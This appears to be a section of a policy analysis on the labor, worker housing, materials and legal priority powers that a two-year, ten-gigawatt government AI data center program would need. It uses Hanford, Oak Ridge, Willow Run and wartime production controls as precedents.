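Strikes hardly affected the schedule at Hanford. Construction workers there struck four times and lost about 15,000 hours, or 0.012 percent of the total. Absenteeism of 5 percent lost about 400 times as many hours. Nearly all of the hours lost to strikes came from disputes between unions over whose members should do a task. In the longest strike, in September 1944, plumbers and steamfitters walked out for 28 hours because managers wanted to bring in other trades and the fitters preferred to work longer hours themselves.

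Oak Ridge had 32 construction strikes by the end of 1946. They lost the project about 343,000 hours, only about 0.15 percent of working time. More than half of those hours were lost in September and October 1945, when carpenters struck for a 10 percent raise. By then the war was over and overtime was shrinking.

National union leaders had promised in December 1941 not to strike during the war. The building unions also had their own reasons to cooperate. Contractors hired craftsmen through the unions as long as the unions could supply them, and usually required anyone else they hired to join. In December 1943 Groves exempted Oak Ridge's laborers from this requirement, because the government was paying to recruit and transport them and he didn't want it to recruit members for the unions too.

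In return, the unions relaxed their rules about which trades could do which work. At Hanford, boilermakers and machinists did pipe work, and carpenters worked as millwrights, who install machinery. The District doubted that the plant would have been finished on schedule without this. An AI program would need a similar concession to use briefly trained workers for electrical work, and the electricians' union would probably demand a lot in return.

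### What the law allows now

The Defense Production Act's power to prioritize covers "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)". The government can therefore use it to get a transformer delivered sooner, but not to require an electrician to take a job.

The government could steer workers indirectly, to some extent. The act also covers services, which it defines to include the construction of facilities, so the government could probably put a priority rating on its agreement with an electrical contractor. The contractor would then have to staff the program's site before a hospital or a private data center, but its electricians could refuse to travel, or quit and join a rival. A blunter method would be to withhold scarce materials from other projects, so that crews with nothing to install would have to look for work elsewhere.

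Congress would have to pass new laws to bring back most of the wartime controls. The act bars wage controls unless Congress approves them in a joint resolution. Its original 1950 version included powers over wages and labor disputes, but these lapsed in 1953. No current law resembles the certificate of availability. Contractors who privately agreed not to hire one another's workers would ordinarily violate antitrust law. The act protects some industry agreements that the government sponsors, but probably not agreements about hiring.

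The government's authority to draft soldiers ended in 1973, so it cannot offer workers draft deferments. A law that drafted civilians to build data centers would face a challenge under the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude. The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, but compulsory work on a site that a private company will own would be much harder to defend.

The law on strikes favors the government more than the law on hiring does. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made it an unfair labor practice to strike over which union should do a job, the kind of dispute that caused nearly all of Hanford's lost hours. It also lets the president ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days if it affects a substantial part of an industry and endangers national health or safety. President Truman first used this power in March 1948, in a dispute at the Oak Ridge laboratory.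 A walkout at a single data center might not meet the test, and individual workers can still quit even under a court order.

Prevailing-wage law is less of an obstacle. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federal construction to pay at least the local going rate. At Hanford the Labor Department set those rates in February 1943, and wage controls then kept contractors from paying much more. Today contractors can exceed the required rates, and a program in a hurry would do so anyway. The act may not apply to private developers on leased federal land. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover CityCenterDC, a private complex on land leased from the District of Columbia. The president can suspend the act in a national emergency, as President Bush did after Hurricane Katrina, but that would save little money and would anger the unions whose members the program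 needs.

The government could still use soldiers. The Army, Navy and Air Force all have construction units with electricians and plumbers, but the electricians probably number in the thousands, and the services need them for other work. Soldiers could fill a gap in one trade for a few months, as they did at Hanford.

Most of the remaining ways to recruit and keep workers are financial. The Hanford fare refund is a good model because it paid people for staying as well as for coming. A bonus of $10,000 for each of 100,000 workers who stayed to the end would cost $1 billion, about 0.2 percent of the ten-gigawatt example's price. The program could also pay for lodging, travel home and guaranteed overtime. But OpenAI or Meta could match all these offers, which the wage boards would have prevented in 1944.

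### Unions on data center sites

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of data center work that union members do. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reported estimates that differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. A spokesperson for the Associated General Contractors estimated that roughly one-third of the workforce is union, assuming that data centers resemble other commercial construction. The pipefitters' union said that its members work on more than 90 percent of data center projects, but that figure includes any project with even one crew of its members. Google said that union members do most of the work on its own data centers.

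Even a union share of one-third is about three times the share among all construction workers. The share is probably higher still for electricians and pipefitters on the largest sites. Data centers supply at least half of the working hours of IBEW Local 26 in the Washington area and at least 40 percent of the hours of building trades members in central Ohio. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania, which had taken no apprentices for four years, was putting together a class of more than 200.

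These unions would be willing partners in a government program. Their leaders already repeat the argument that the country is in a race with China, and they have lobbied against a proposed moratorium on data centers in Maine and tighter rules in Illinois. A local with too few members can also call in journeymen from other parts of the country, which is some of the work Hanford's recruiters did. But the unions are friendly to private builders too, so their support wouldn't necessarily move workers from private sites to government ones.

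Unions and builders usually put such a partnership in writing as a project labor agreement, a contract they sign before hiring starts. It covers every contractor on the site and normally sets pay and hours, sends hiring through union halls and bans strikes. Levy reports labor agreements for the Stargate campus in Michigan and for Project Blue, a data center campus in Arizona. Since President Biden's 2022 order, federal policy has been to require project labor agreements on most government construction contracts of $35 million or more. President Trump's budget office kept the policy in 2025.

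Such an agreement could reproduce much of the wartime bargain by voluntary means. Unions could accept mixed crews and flexible job boundaries in exchange for steady work and a promise to train their apprentices. Nonunion contractors would object that the agreement shuts them out. A program of this size would need their workers, so the agreement would have to let these contractors bid and keep their own crews.

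### The Hanford ratio at ten gigawatts

The ten-gigawatt example needs about 100,000 workers at its peak. It would have to hire about 210,000 people in two years at Hanford's rate of 2.1 hires per peak job, or 330,000 at the rate of 3.3 that the deferment records suggest. Recruiting them would be affordable. Even if recruiting each worker cost a week's pay, say $3,800 for an electrician working 60 hours, the total for 210,000 recruits would be about $800 million.

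Electricians are a harder problem. If the program employed 25,000 to 33,000 at its peak, it would have to hire 52,000 to 69,000 over its life, or 6 to 8 percent of all the electricians in the country. If they all needed Top Secret clearances, their applications would equal a third to a half of the current backlog of investigations. Even if heavy prefabrication cut the peak to 15,000, the program would have to hire about 31,000.

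The ratio may be too high for today, because Hanford was remote, its workers lived in barracks, and the Army was taking men away throughout. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 4 to 5 percent of American construction workers have left their employers each month in recent years, including those laid off when projects ended. At 5 percent a month, an average workforce of 54,000 would lose about 65,000 people in two years. Replacing them all would bring total hires to 165,000, or about 1.6 per peak job. The program wouldn't have to replace those who left after the peak, so it would need fewer hires than that.

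A turnover estimate based on Hanford may be too low. Hanford workers who quit risked sixty days without a job, and perhaps the draft, and could expect little more pay elsewhere, whereas an electrician who quits the program could start at another data center the following Monday, possibly for more money. A two-year program would also take on many new workers at once, and Hanford lost people fastest in their first four weeks.

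Site location would probably determine which error is larger. Ten campuses near cities, each with a tenth of the work, could hire people who commute from home, and turnover might stay near the usual rate for construction. A single 10 GW campus in rural Ohio or west Texas would be much more like Hanford, with more than twice as many workers.

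## Housing the workforce

Workers can't start at a remote site until they have somewhere to sleep. The Manhattan District gave housing precedence over all other work at Hanford, because the number of beds limited how many people the contractors could hire. The usual solution is a construction camp, with temporary housing and services beside the site. Americans each use about 80 gallons of water a day at home, so a camp of 50,000 people would need about 4 million gallons a day and a sewage system that can handle most of it. The camp also has to serve 150,000 meals a day, run buses to the work, and provide police, firefighters and a hospital. If workers bring their children, it needs schools.

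### The camp at Hanford

The planners at Hanford first assumed that nearby towns could house about half of the construction workers. A survey found room for only a few thousand, and the workforce turned out to be larger than estimated. Du Pont put the construction camp at the old village of Hanford, which had about 125 residents, a railroad, a water system and electricity. The plants farthest from the camp could also start running while people still lived there.

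According to the Manhattan District's construction history, the camp had places for about 51,000 people.

| Housing | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Men's barracks | 131 | 24,300 |
| Women's barracks | 64, plus 3 converted from men's | 4,900 |
| Plywood huts | nearly 600, many of them double | 10,000 |
| Trailer lots | about 3,600 | 12,000 |

When the builders ran short of labor early in 1944, they switched from barracks to factory-made huts, which took fewer hours to put up. Men slept two to a room in the barracks and ten or eleven to a unit in the huts.

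Other accounts give different populations, mostly because they count different people. Former workers interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Hanford Construction Camp* remembered 40,000 people in barracks and 10,000 in trailers, close to the official count. One of them said 55,000 people were employed, but the construction payroll peaked at 45,090. The difference between the payroll and the 51,000 places is mainly families. If every barracks bed and hut was full and each trailer housed one worker, about 42,600 workers lived in the camp, and the other 2,500 could have lived in Richland and nearby towns. The National Park Service says the camp held nearly 50,000 "workers" at its peak in late 1944, but that figure probably includes wives and children, and the payroll peaked in June.

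Work on the first barracks began in early April 1943. The first schedule called for the camp to be finished in December 1943, but it was not essentially complete until the end of July 1944, about a month after the workforce had peaked. Crews could get a group of barracks ready in a week to ten days, and at their best they finished ten buildings a week, or roughly 1,900 beds. But boilers, toilets and heating coils often arrived late, so some workers lived for months in barracks without complete heating or plumbing. Early arrivals slept in Army tents with wooden floors.

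In December 1943 about 6,900 people were building the camp, more than twice as many as first scheduled and equal to 15 percent of the project's eventual peak workforce. To free up these workers, du Pont cut back work on the plutonium plants from late September to early December. A delay that long would use up about a tenth of a two-year schedule.

Eight mess halls fed the Hanford camp. Harry Petcher, who worked for the catering contractor, remembered making 50,000 to 55,000 box lunches a day with about 370 staff, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Life at Hanford*. That is more than one for each person on the payroll, so either men on ten-hour shifts took two or his figure is too high. About 900 buses carried workers to the plant areas. Enrollment at the village school rose from about 65 before the project to about 650 when school opened in September 1943. The federal government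 raised the rations of gasoline, food and beer for the surrounding counties so that 50,000 newcomers would not cause shortages in local shops.

Du Pont separated residents by race and sex. Black men had 21 of the men's barracks and some of the huts, and Black families had one small trailer camp with about 75 lots. The District's history says there was no segregation at first and that Black residents asked for separate quarters after a few months. That account is doubtful, because the same officials recorded the first group of barracks as housing for white men. At Christmas, white workers could see well-known bands and circus acts, while Black workers mostly got cards and bingo, according to Distillations' *Christmas at Hanford* (2008). A barbed-wire fence surrounded the women's barracks, and du Pont hired a college dean to look after the women, many of them just out of high school.

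### Oak Ridge and Richland

The Army at first expected construction workers at Oak Ridge to live off the site. Bad roads and a lack of rooms nearby made it hard to find and keep workers, so the Army built camps. One of them, Happy Valley, housed about 15,000 people next to a uranium enrichment plant. A trailer camp in another valley had about 4,000 units.

The planners also had to keep enlarging the permanent town. The first plan, in October 1942, was for 13,000 people. A year later the target was 42,000, and late in 1944 the forecast reached 62,000. The population peaked at 75,000 in May 1945, nearly six times the first plan. The Army had designed one neighborhood for Black residents but gave it to white employees and housed Black workers in one-room huts.

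A town the size of Oak Ridge needs a large staff to run it. The Turner Construction subsidiary that provided its services had about 10,500 people at its peak, including subcontractors and shopkeepers, or one for every seven residents. Turner is now a general contractor on Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, where it has again had to find housing for its workers.

Richland was intended for the people who would run Hanford's plants. Construction and operating staff would normally have lived beside the plants, but the Army and du Pont could not arrange that at Hanford because scientists thought operating staff could not safely live within ten miles of the reactors and plutonium separation plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Richland Town Site*. Richland was about 25 miles away. Its planned population rose from 6,500 to 17,500, and its population peaked at 15,401 in the spring of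 1945. Richland also relieved the construction camp, since construction staff occupied 80 percent of the town's housing until January 1944.

An AI campus needs very little permanent housing. The tax agreements for the Abilene campus require just over 400 permanent jobs, so nearly all the construction workers would leave when the work ended, and a town built for them would be mostly empty.

### Willow Run

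Ford's Willow Run plant, which built B-24 bombers on an assembly line about 30 miles west of Detroit, opened without enough housing for its workers. Ford broke ground in spring 1941 and expected to employ as many as 100,000 people, but the nearest town, Ypsilanti, had about 12,000 residents. Most workers had to commute from the Detroit area while the government rationed gasoline and tires.

Federal officials and the auto workers' union wanted a permanent "Bomber City" of about 6,000 homes. Ford and county officials opposed it, materials were scarce, and the government dropped the plan in 1942. It built temporary dormitories and family housing instead, but the first opened in early 1943, after Ford had begun delivering bombers.

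Meanwhile, Ford struggled to keep workers at the plant, hiring 2,900 people in one month and losing 3,100. The plant finished only 56 bombers in 1942, and critics nicknamed it "Will It Run". By the spring of 1944 it was making more than 400 a month.

The housing shortage was only one cause of the slow start. The Army also kept changing the bomber's design, and Ford's engineers were learning to build aircraft with methods they had developed for cars. Ford's workforce peaked at about 42,000 in June 1943 and then shrank while output rose, partly because the company moved production of many parts to plants in places where workers already had homes. This greatly reduced the housing need that Bomber City was meant to meet.

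Willow Run lost about 8 percent of its workforce that month, less than half the rate at Hanford, where nearly everyone had a bed. Factory jobs are steadier than construction jobs, and Detroit was a much better place than the desert to spend a day off. The camp at Hanford made hiring possible, but it did not make people want to stay.

### Federal war housing

The Lanham Act of October 1940 had already funded government-built homes for defense workers where private builders would not or could not supply enough. A 1941 amendment added schools, hospitals, water systems and sewers, and some Lanham Act money went to Hanford's school and nursery.

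Between 1940 and 1944 the US government built about 625,000 homes under the Lanham Act for nearly $1 billion, or about $1,600 each (roughly $22,000 in 2025 prices). More than 580,000 of them were temporary, including plywood dormitories and trailers. To keep the government from competing with private landlords, the act required officials to remove the temporary housing after the war, but many families were still living in it in the 1950s.

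The program averaged about 150,000 homes a year, and single projects could be built quickly. At Vanport, near Portland, Oregon, the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser began building nearly 10,000 apartments for shipyard workers in September 1942. The first families moved in that December, and the town soon held about 40,000 people. The Maritime Commission, which ordered merchant ships, paid for Vanport directly because the normal housing program seemed too slow. Kaiser had built on low ground beside the Columbia River, and a flood destroyed the whole town in 1948.

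Private firms would have to provide most of the housing today, because no federal agency builds it on this scale. Ordinary workers are also better housed than they were in 1943, so an electrician who can earn the same money in northern Virginia is unlikely to agree to share a hut with ten others.

### Camps for data center workers

Since 2025 developers have been building worker camps again, mostly with firms that used to house oilfield crews and, in some cases, detained immigrants. Galaxy Digital is converting a bitcoin mine in Dickens County, Texas, into a 1.6 GW data center, and the lodging firm Target Hospitality runs a camp for the construction workers. Target signed a $43 million contract for the first 250 beds and then added 800 more for $89 million, according to The Star's *AI 'man camps' offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Target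 expects to house 1,500 people there, which would nearly double the county's population. Residents get free meals, a gym and a golf simulator.

The business of housing these workers in camps has grown quickly. Mann Publications' *Newswire Hospitality* reports that Target Hospitality has a contract for a camp of about 4,000 people at a data center campus in North Texas. Between January and the middle of 2026, the company signed contracts worth $1.4 billion for more than 9,000 beds at AI data centers and power plants, according to Webull's *Target Hospitality (TH) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Some camps serve only power plants. For example, Target Hospitality has a $129 million contract to house workers at a multi-gigawatt plant in West Texas that will supply data centers.

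These contracts cost about $156,000 a bed, which covers building the camp and then running it, with meals, for several years. Spread over two years, that is about $214 a night. The usual alternative is a per diem, a daily allowance for lodging and food. The standard federal rate for government travelers was $178 a day in fiscal 2026. Employers can pay up to the federal rate tax-free to workers who keep a home elsewhere, but only if the job is expected to last a year or less. Anyone who signed up for a full two-year program would owe tax on the allowance.

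Some workers who could live in a camp choose not to. Near Hyperion, Corporate Mobile Housing turned a 31-acre dirt pit into a village for up to 500 workers, who pay for their own rooms, often from a per diem that Turner provides. In mid-February 2026, weeks after it opened, about 90 people were living in its mobile homes and 30 of its RV spaces were rented. The company expected more as the site grew.

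Civeo, another oilfield lodging specialist, says it can open a basic camp in 90 to 120 days. An executive at Atco, a Canadian competitor, told Bloomberg in January that a client had just asked for 2,000 beds by April and that this was "just not possible". In Norway, the British company Nscale improvised by renting a former detention barge for workers on a data center of only 30 MW (Wilkins, 2026, *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge to House Contract Construction*).

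### What happened in Abilene

Abilene, a city of more than 100,000 that was already short about 5,600 homes, took in up to 9,000 workers for the first Stargate campus, largely without a purpose-built camp. *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026) reported that the average asking rent on Zillow was $2,395 a month by early 2026, $1,000 more than a year earlier. Sitting tenants probably saw smaller increases, because such averages cover homes on offer and can shift when landlords start listing furnished houses for crews. But the motels and RV parks were also full, and some workers slept in their trucks.

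Poorer residents suffered most. The city's housing authority used to place about 80 percent of people with rent vouchers within 90 days, but by then it was placing about half. More than 100 incoming students at a local university had nowhere to live, according to Texas Standard's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*. A homebuilder told The Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to finish. Trucks damaged the roads, and commuters clogged the highway to the site every morning. City leaders point out that sales tax revenue in 2025 was 40 percent above its recent average, and they have approved a 1,000-unit housing project.

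Residents of Dickens County, which has a camp, complained to The Star mainly about queues at the shops and heavy traffic on old farm roads. The camp seems to have spared local tenants much of what happened in Abilene. But when a site closes, the lodging firm can truck the buildings away, and the county loses most of the spending that came with them.

### Ten gigawatts on one site or five

If the program put all 10 GW on one rural site, the site would have about 100,000 workers at its peak. Perhaps 10,000 of them would already live close enough to commute, but the camp would also have to house about 10,000 cooks, cleaners, drivers and guards, even if it were staffed more leanly than Oak Ridge. It would therefore need about 100,000 beds. By comparison, Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is building the Portsmouth campus, has about 27,000 residents.

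Hanford's camp covered about six square miles, or 75 acres per thousand residents. Corporate Mobile Housing's village in Louisiana works out to 62 acres per thousand. At those densities, 100,000 beds would take 6,200 to 7,500 acres, or around ten square miles. That is nearly as much land as ten gigawatts of data centers would cover at Abilene's density. Multi-story buildings would shrink the camp but take longer to build.

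Time is a bigger problem than land. Hanford added housing for about 3,200 people a month on average. At that pace, housing 100,000 would take 31 months, longer than the whole program, and at Hanford's best weekly pace it would take about a year. The program would need most of its beds by around the fifteenth month, when nearly all the buildings would be in fit-out, so it would have to add housing about twice as fast as Hanford's average from the first day.

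Four-bedroom manufactured homes could give each worker a private room, and 25,000 of them would be about a quarter of what American factories ship in a year. Crews would still have to lay the streets, sewers and cables. Scaling up from the 6,900 people who built Hanford's camp suggests that construction would take about 13,500 workers at its peak. Factory-built homes would cut that number, but much of the remaining work would require plumbers and electricians, whom the data centers also need.

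Suppose the program builds five 2 GW campuses, each near a metropolitan area of about 600,000 people. Each campus needs 20,000 workers at its peak. An area that size has about 15,000 construction workers, and the campus might attract a quarter of them, or nearly 4,000. Another 6,000 workers from outside could rent rooms in town. They would add 1 percent to the population, compared with roughly 7 percent in Abilene. The remaining 10,000 would need a camp.

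| | One site of 10 GW | Five sites of 2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Peak workers | 100,000 | 20,000 at each |
| Camp beds | 100,000 | 10,000 at each, 50,000 in all |
| Camp land | 6,200–7,500 acres | 620–750 acres at each |
| Time at Hanford's average pace | 31 months | 3 months at each |
| Cost at $156,000 a bed | $15.6 billion | $7.8 billion |

Three months is too optimistic, because it assumes five crews as large as Hanford's working at the same time. Even at half that pace, the beds would be ready well before the electricians arrived. The larger camp would also be affordable, since it would cost slightly more than the $14 billion in wages but less than 3 percent of the program's $550 billion.

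The number of commuters is the weakest assumption in the five-site case, and how far off it is depends on the choice of cities. Of the first four federal sites that the Department of Energy picked for data centers, Oak Ridge and Savannah River are within reach of cities this large (Knoxville and Augusta), but the Idaho laboratory and Paducah are not. If nobody commuted or rented, each site would need 20,000 beds, which would take about six months to build at Hanford's average pace. That is still far more manageable than building 100,000 in one place.

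A single site needs only one fence and one set of gates and inspectors. All the chips can also sit close together, which makes it easier to train one model on all of them, as Aschenbrenner envisioned for his 10 GW cluster. Dean's forecast for the leading AI company spreads the same capacity over many sites, which would make it much easier to house the workers.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for choosing one remote site than control over who comes and goes, since satellites would find a 10 GW campus as easily as five smaller ones. Five sites would need more guards and inspectors, though less than five times as many, and the extra staff would cost much less than a second Hanford camp. A government that cares most about finishing in two years should therefore choose several sites near sizable cities, unless its engineers can show that the training run won't work across them.

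## Materials, electrical equipment and chips

The program needs about the same amount of steel, copper and electrical equipment whether it builds on one site or five. A 10 GW program could buy the metal without much trouble, but it would struggle to get the equipment made from it, because buyers already wait years for large transformers and gas turbines.

### Steel, concrete and copper

Steel Industry News, a trade newsletter, reports that a data center building of one to two million square feet uses 15,000 to 30,000 tons of steel. The Abilene campus has about 4 million square feet for its 1.2 GW. At those ratios, a gigawatt would need about 50,000 tons of steel, and the ten-gigawatt example would need about 500,000. American mills make nearly 90 million tons a year, so the program would use about 0.3 percent of their output in each of its two years, not counting steel for power plants.

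Cement is no harder to find. Bloomberg Government's *The Data Center Surge Has a Hidden Source of Carbon Emissions* (2026) cites an estimate by the environmental nonprofit RMI that data center expansion will use 2 million metric tons through 2030. The United States uses about 100 million tons a year.

Estimates for copper vary more, and Tom's Hardware calls the tonnage per megawatt the crucial unknown. Microsoft's 80 MW site in Chicago used about 2,100 tonnes, or 26 tonnes per megawatt, including the power connections on and near the site, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The figure for the facility alone is about 12 tonnes per megawatt. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie likewise estimates that generating power on site roughly doubles a data center's need for metals. One of its analysts put the total, including the grid, at three to four times the amount inside the data center,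 according to The Northern Miner's *The metals AI data centres need most aren't inside them*.

The ten-gigawatt example would therefore use about 260,000 tonnes of copper, or up to 480,000 if the grid multiplier applies to copper alone. Americans use about 1.7 million tonnes of refined copper a year, so the program would take 8 to 14 percent of that in each of two years. This would raise prices for other buyers, but the program could outbid them, and it would use no more than about 1 percent of the world's supply. Some builders would also switch to aluminum, which already carries much of the power inside data halls.

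### The waits for equipment

The program needs large transformers at the power plants to raise the voltage for transmission, as well as those at the data centers that lower it. If each handles 250 MW, the example needs 40 at the plants and 40 at the data centers, or about 100 with spares.

In a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the largest, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144. If the program ordered both kinds on its first day, they would arrive about five and nine months after its deadline, respectively. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion piece by a company co-founder, gives waits of up to four years. Between 2019 and 2025, demand rose 274 percent for power plant transformers and 116 percent for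 substation transformers. Prices rose about 80 percent in five years.

Transformer factories are waiting for parts. The bushings that carry high-voltage current through a transformer's casing have two-year lead times, according to Patel's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026). Dunlop says the mills that make the special steel for transformer cores are running at capacity. A government that prioritized its transformer order would also have to prioritize the bushings and steel.

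The shortage of gas turbines is worse. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* cites Wood Mackenzie's figures of 110 GW of orders worldwide at the end of 2025, factory capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year, and lead times of six years. Some of those orders are probably precautionary, because buyers who expect a long wait order early, which makes the wait longer. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their power to Microsoft.

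The rest of the equipment is easier to make but still slow to arrive. A large diesel generator supplies about 3 MW, so full backup for 10 GW would take more than 3,300 of them. If a chiller removes 2 to 5 MW of heat, cooling 8 GW of computers would take 1,600 to 4,000, though newer chips that tolerate warmer water need fewer. Every hall also needs rows of switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that route power and cut it off when something fails. Switchgear and large generators often take a year or more to arrive. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) attributes the 80% figure to the supplier Hubbell.

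| | Rough need for 10 GW | Compared with | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 500,000 tons | 90 million tons a year from US mills | Weeks to months |
| Copper | 260,000–480,000 tonnes | 1.7 million tonnes a year used in the US | Weeks to months |
| Large transformers | 100 | 750 bought in the US in 2019 | 128–144 weeks on average |
| Gas turbines | 10 GW | 60–70 GW a year from all makers | Up to six years |

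The United States imported more than 80 percent of the large transformers it bought in 2019, and an American priority rating does not legally bind factories in South Korea or Mexico.

### How priority ratings lost their meaning

In 1941 the American system of priority ratings had three letters, each with ten grades, and suppliers had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders. A contractor could pass its rating on to its suppliers, so a tank builder's order for bearings had the same priority as the order for the tank.

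Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how quickly the priority ratings broke down. Officials could avoid blame for late contracts by rating every contract A-1, and prime contractors rated their subcontracts A-1 for the same reason. The rating became a "hunting license" that let its holder look for materials but didn't guarantee them. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA, a process historians call priorities inflation.

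Priority ratings also did not limit orders to what factories could make, and in 1942 the armed forces ordered far more than that. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of the government's history of the war administration, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped for short periods that summer and fall because materials ran out. Inspectors found steel in shipyards that couldn't use it for 18 months, while builders of urgently needed escort ships did not have enough. A manufacturer with more top-rated orders than it could fill had to take them in the order they arrived, so the Navy might get electrical equipment for a ship a year from launch while an urgent Army order waited.

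The War Production Board, which directed wartime industry from January 1942, first tried to decide what materials each large contractor could buy. About 10,000 contractors had to report their needs and inventories to Washington. The board had too few staff for this, and the armed forces and some big manufacturers opposed the system.

### Fixed shares of steel, copper and aluminum

The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942, replaced most of this with rationing. It covered only steel, copper and aluminum, and the board no longer dealt with most factories directly. Every quarter the agencies with war programs, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, told the board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency a share. The agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed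 parts of it to their subcontractors. Each allotment had a number, and mills shipped metal only for orders that carried one. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, and the board expected mills to supply 15.4 million. It allotted 16.7 million, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills. The agencies had to cut their programs to fit their allotments, which preference ratings had never made them do. In *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, Gropman (1996) considers the revolutionary step to be that these ratings no longer affected deliveries of metal. All programs the board approved had an equal claim to their allotments.

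Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan deserves little of the credit for the near doubling of munitions output between 1942 and 1943, which is the main source of its very high reputation. It became compulsory only in July 1943, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminum output in October, and both then fell because orders fell. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel they received, which suggests that the ration tickets weren't very valuable.

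Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested the monthly figures for sudden changes in growth. Production of most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition sped up between those dates, in February 1943, before the plan had started. They suggest that the mobilization was closer to a gold rush, in which companies and workers responded to the good prices the government offered, and that the early delays came mostly from the time it takes to build factories.

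The timing evidence is convincing about total output, but it doesn't show whether the plan helped the most urgent goods get finished first. A program to build landing craft could gain steel from a less urgent one without any change in the national total. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's own shipyard figures leave open the possibility that the plan helped in this way. Steel stocks at the yards fell to a low in August 1943, and productivity at its peak was up to 12 percent higher than when compulsory rationing began, though they attribute most of that rise to long production runs.

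The plan also didn't cover components such as valves, motors and bearings, which stayed on priority ratings. *Full Tide of War* describes how, from February 1943, the board listed the critical components, checked when each customer really needed them, moved orders from overloaded factories to idle ones, and froze the resulting schedules so that nobody could jump ahead. An AI program would need a scheduling system like this far more than it would need copper rationing. Its transformers would run late because too few factories make them, and an extra allotment of copper wouldn't help a factory that is already full.

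### Emergency ratings and borrowed silver

The Manhattan Project's original AA-3 priority rating helped to hide the project's importance. The rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944. By then AA-1 gave an order much less priority than the name suggests. In early 1943, when the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, 80 percent of the company's orders were already rated AA-1.

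The project got its materials mainly through exceptions to the priority rules. In September 1942 it received authority to assign a AAA rating to anything it could not otherwise get in time. According to the Manhattan District's history of the priorities program, this was the only delegation of its kind. The board normally wanted a detailed reason for every AAA rating, but secrecy ruled that out, so it let the District's liaison officer in Washington decide alone and report each case within 24 hours. He used the power sparingly. The project's AAA ratings through March 1946 covered about $77 million of orders, roughly 4 percent of the project's cost. Even so, the project accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA orders in the country in the five months from October 1944.

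Within the project, the top rating, AAA, underwent some of the same inflation. Thordarson Electric, a Chicago company that made small transformers and filters, had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the project, each with a contractor or officer insisting that his was the most important job in the war. The District itself then scheduled nearly the whole plant for about a year, which ended the confusion.

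A priority rating also could not create capacity, and in practice it took workers from other production. Allis-Chalmers kept falling behind on blowers for the uranium enrichment plant. The Manhattan District obtained AAA ratings in April 1944 and then an order putting the blowers ahead of all other work, but they were still late. In August, officials moved about 300 machinists from other work at the company's main plant.

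The District's officers also searched for existing equipment. Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools early in 1944, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The officers learned that the government was cancelling airplane contracts at a factory on Long Island, stationed a man there to stop anyone else from taking the tools, and had Army trucks waiting. Over the whole project they obtained about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones.

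The Manhattan Project's most famous substitution was silver for copper. One of its enrichment plants at Oak Ridge separated uranium with huge electromagnets, and winding their coils with copper would have taken metal from artillery shell production. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury had a large stock of it. The Manhattan District first estimated that it needed 6,000 tons but eventually borrowed about 14,700 tons, worth about $250 million. It kept the silver under guard and returned nearly all of it after the war.

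Borrowing on this scale would not help much now, because the Treasury's silver weighed about 5 percent as much as the copper in the ten-gigawatt example. Buying used equipment is a better precedent, and data center developers are already buying old gas turbines because they can't wait for new ones.

### The Defense Production Act now

During the Korean War, the government used the Defense Production Act to run a second Controlled Materials Plan, which lasted until 1953. The act gives the president three main powers over goods. He can require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. He can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, but he can control a material across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense. He can also use loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production.

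The modern system has only two ratings, DO and the rarer DX, which takes priority. If two orders have the same rating, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier required delivery date, an improvement on the wartime rule. As in 1941, contractors pass their ratings down to their suppliers. A company that misses another customer's deadline because it filled a rated order is protected from lawsuits, so that customer bears the loss.

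The government can't use the act to requisition power plants, although Berg and Ho assumed it could. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In an emergency, the Energy Department can order plants to keep running or connect to the grid for a limited time, but it does so under a different law and doesn't take ownership.

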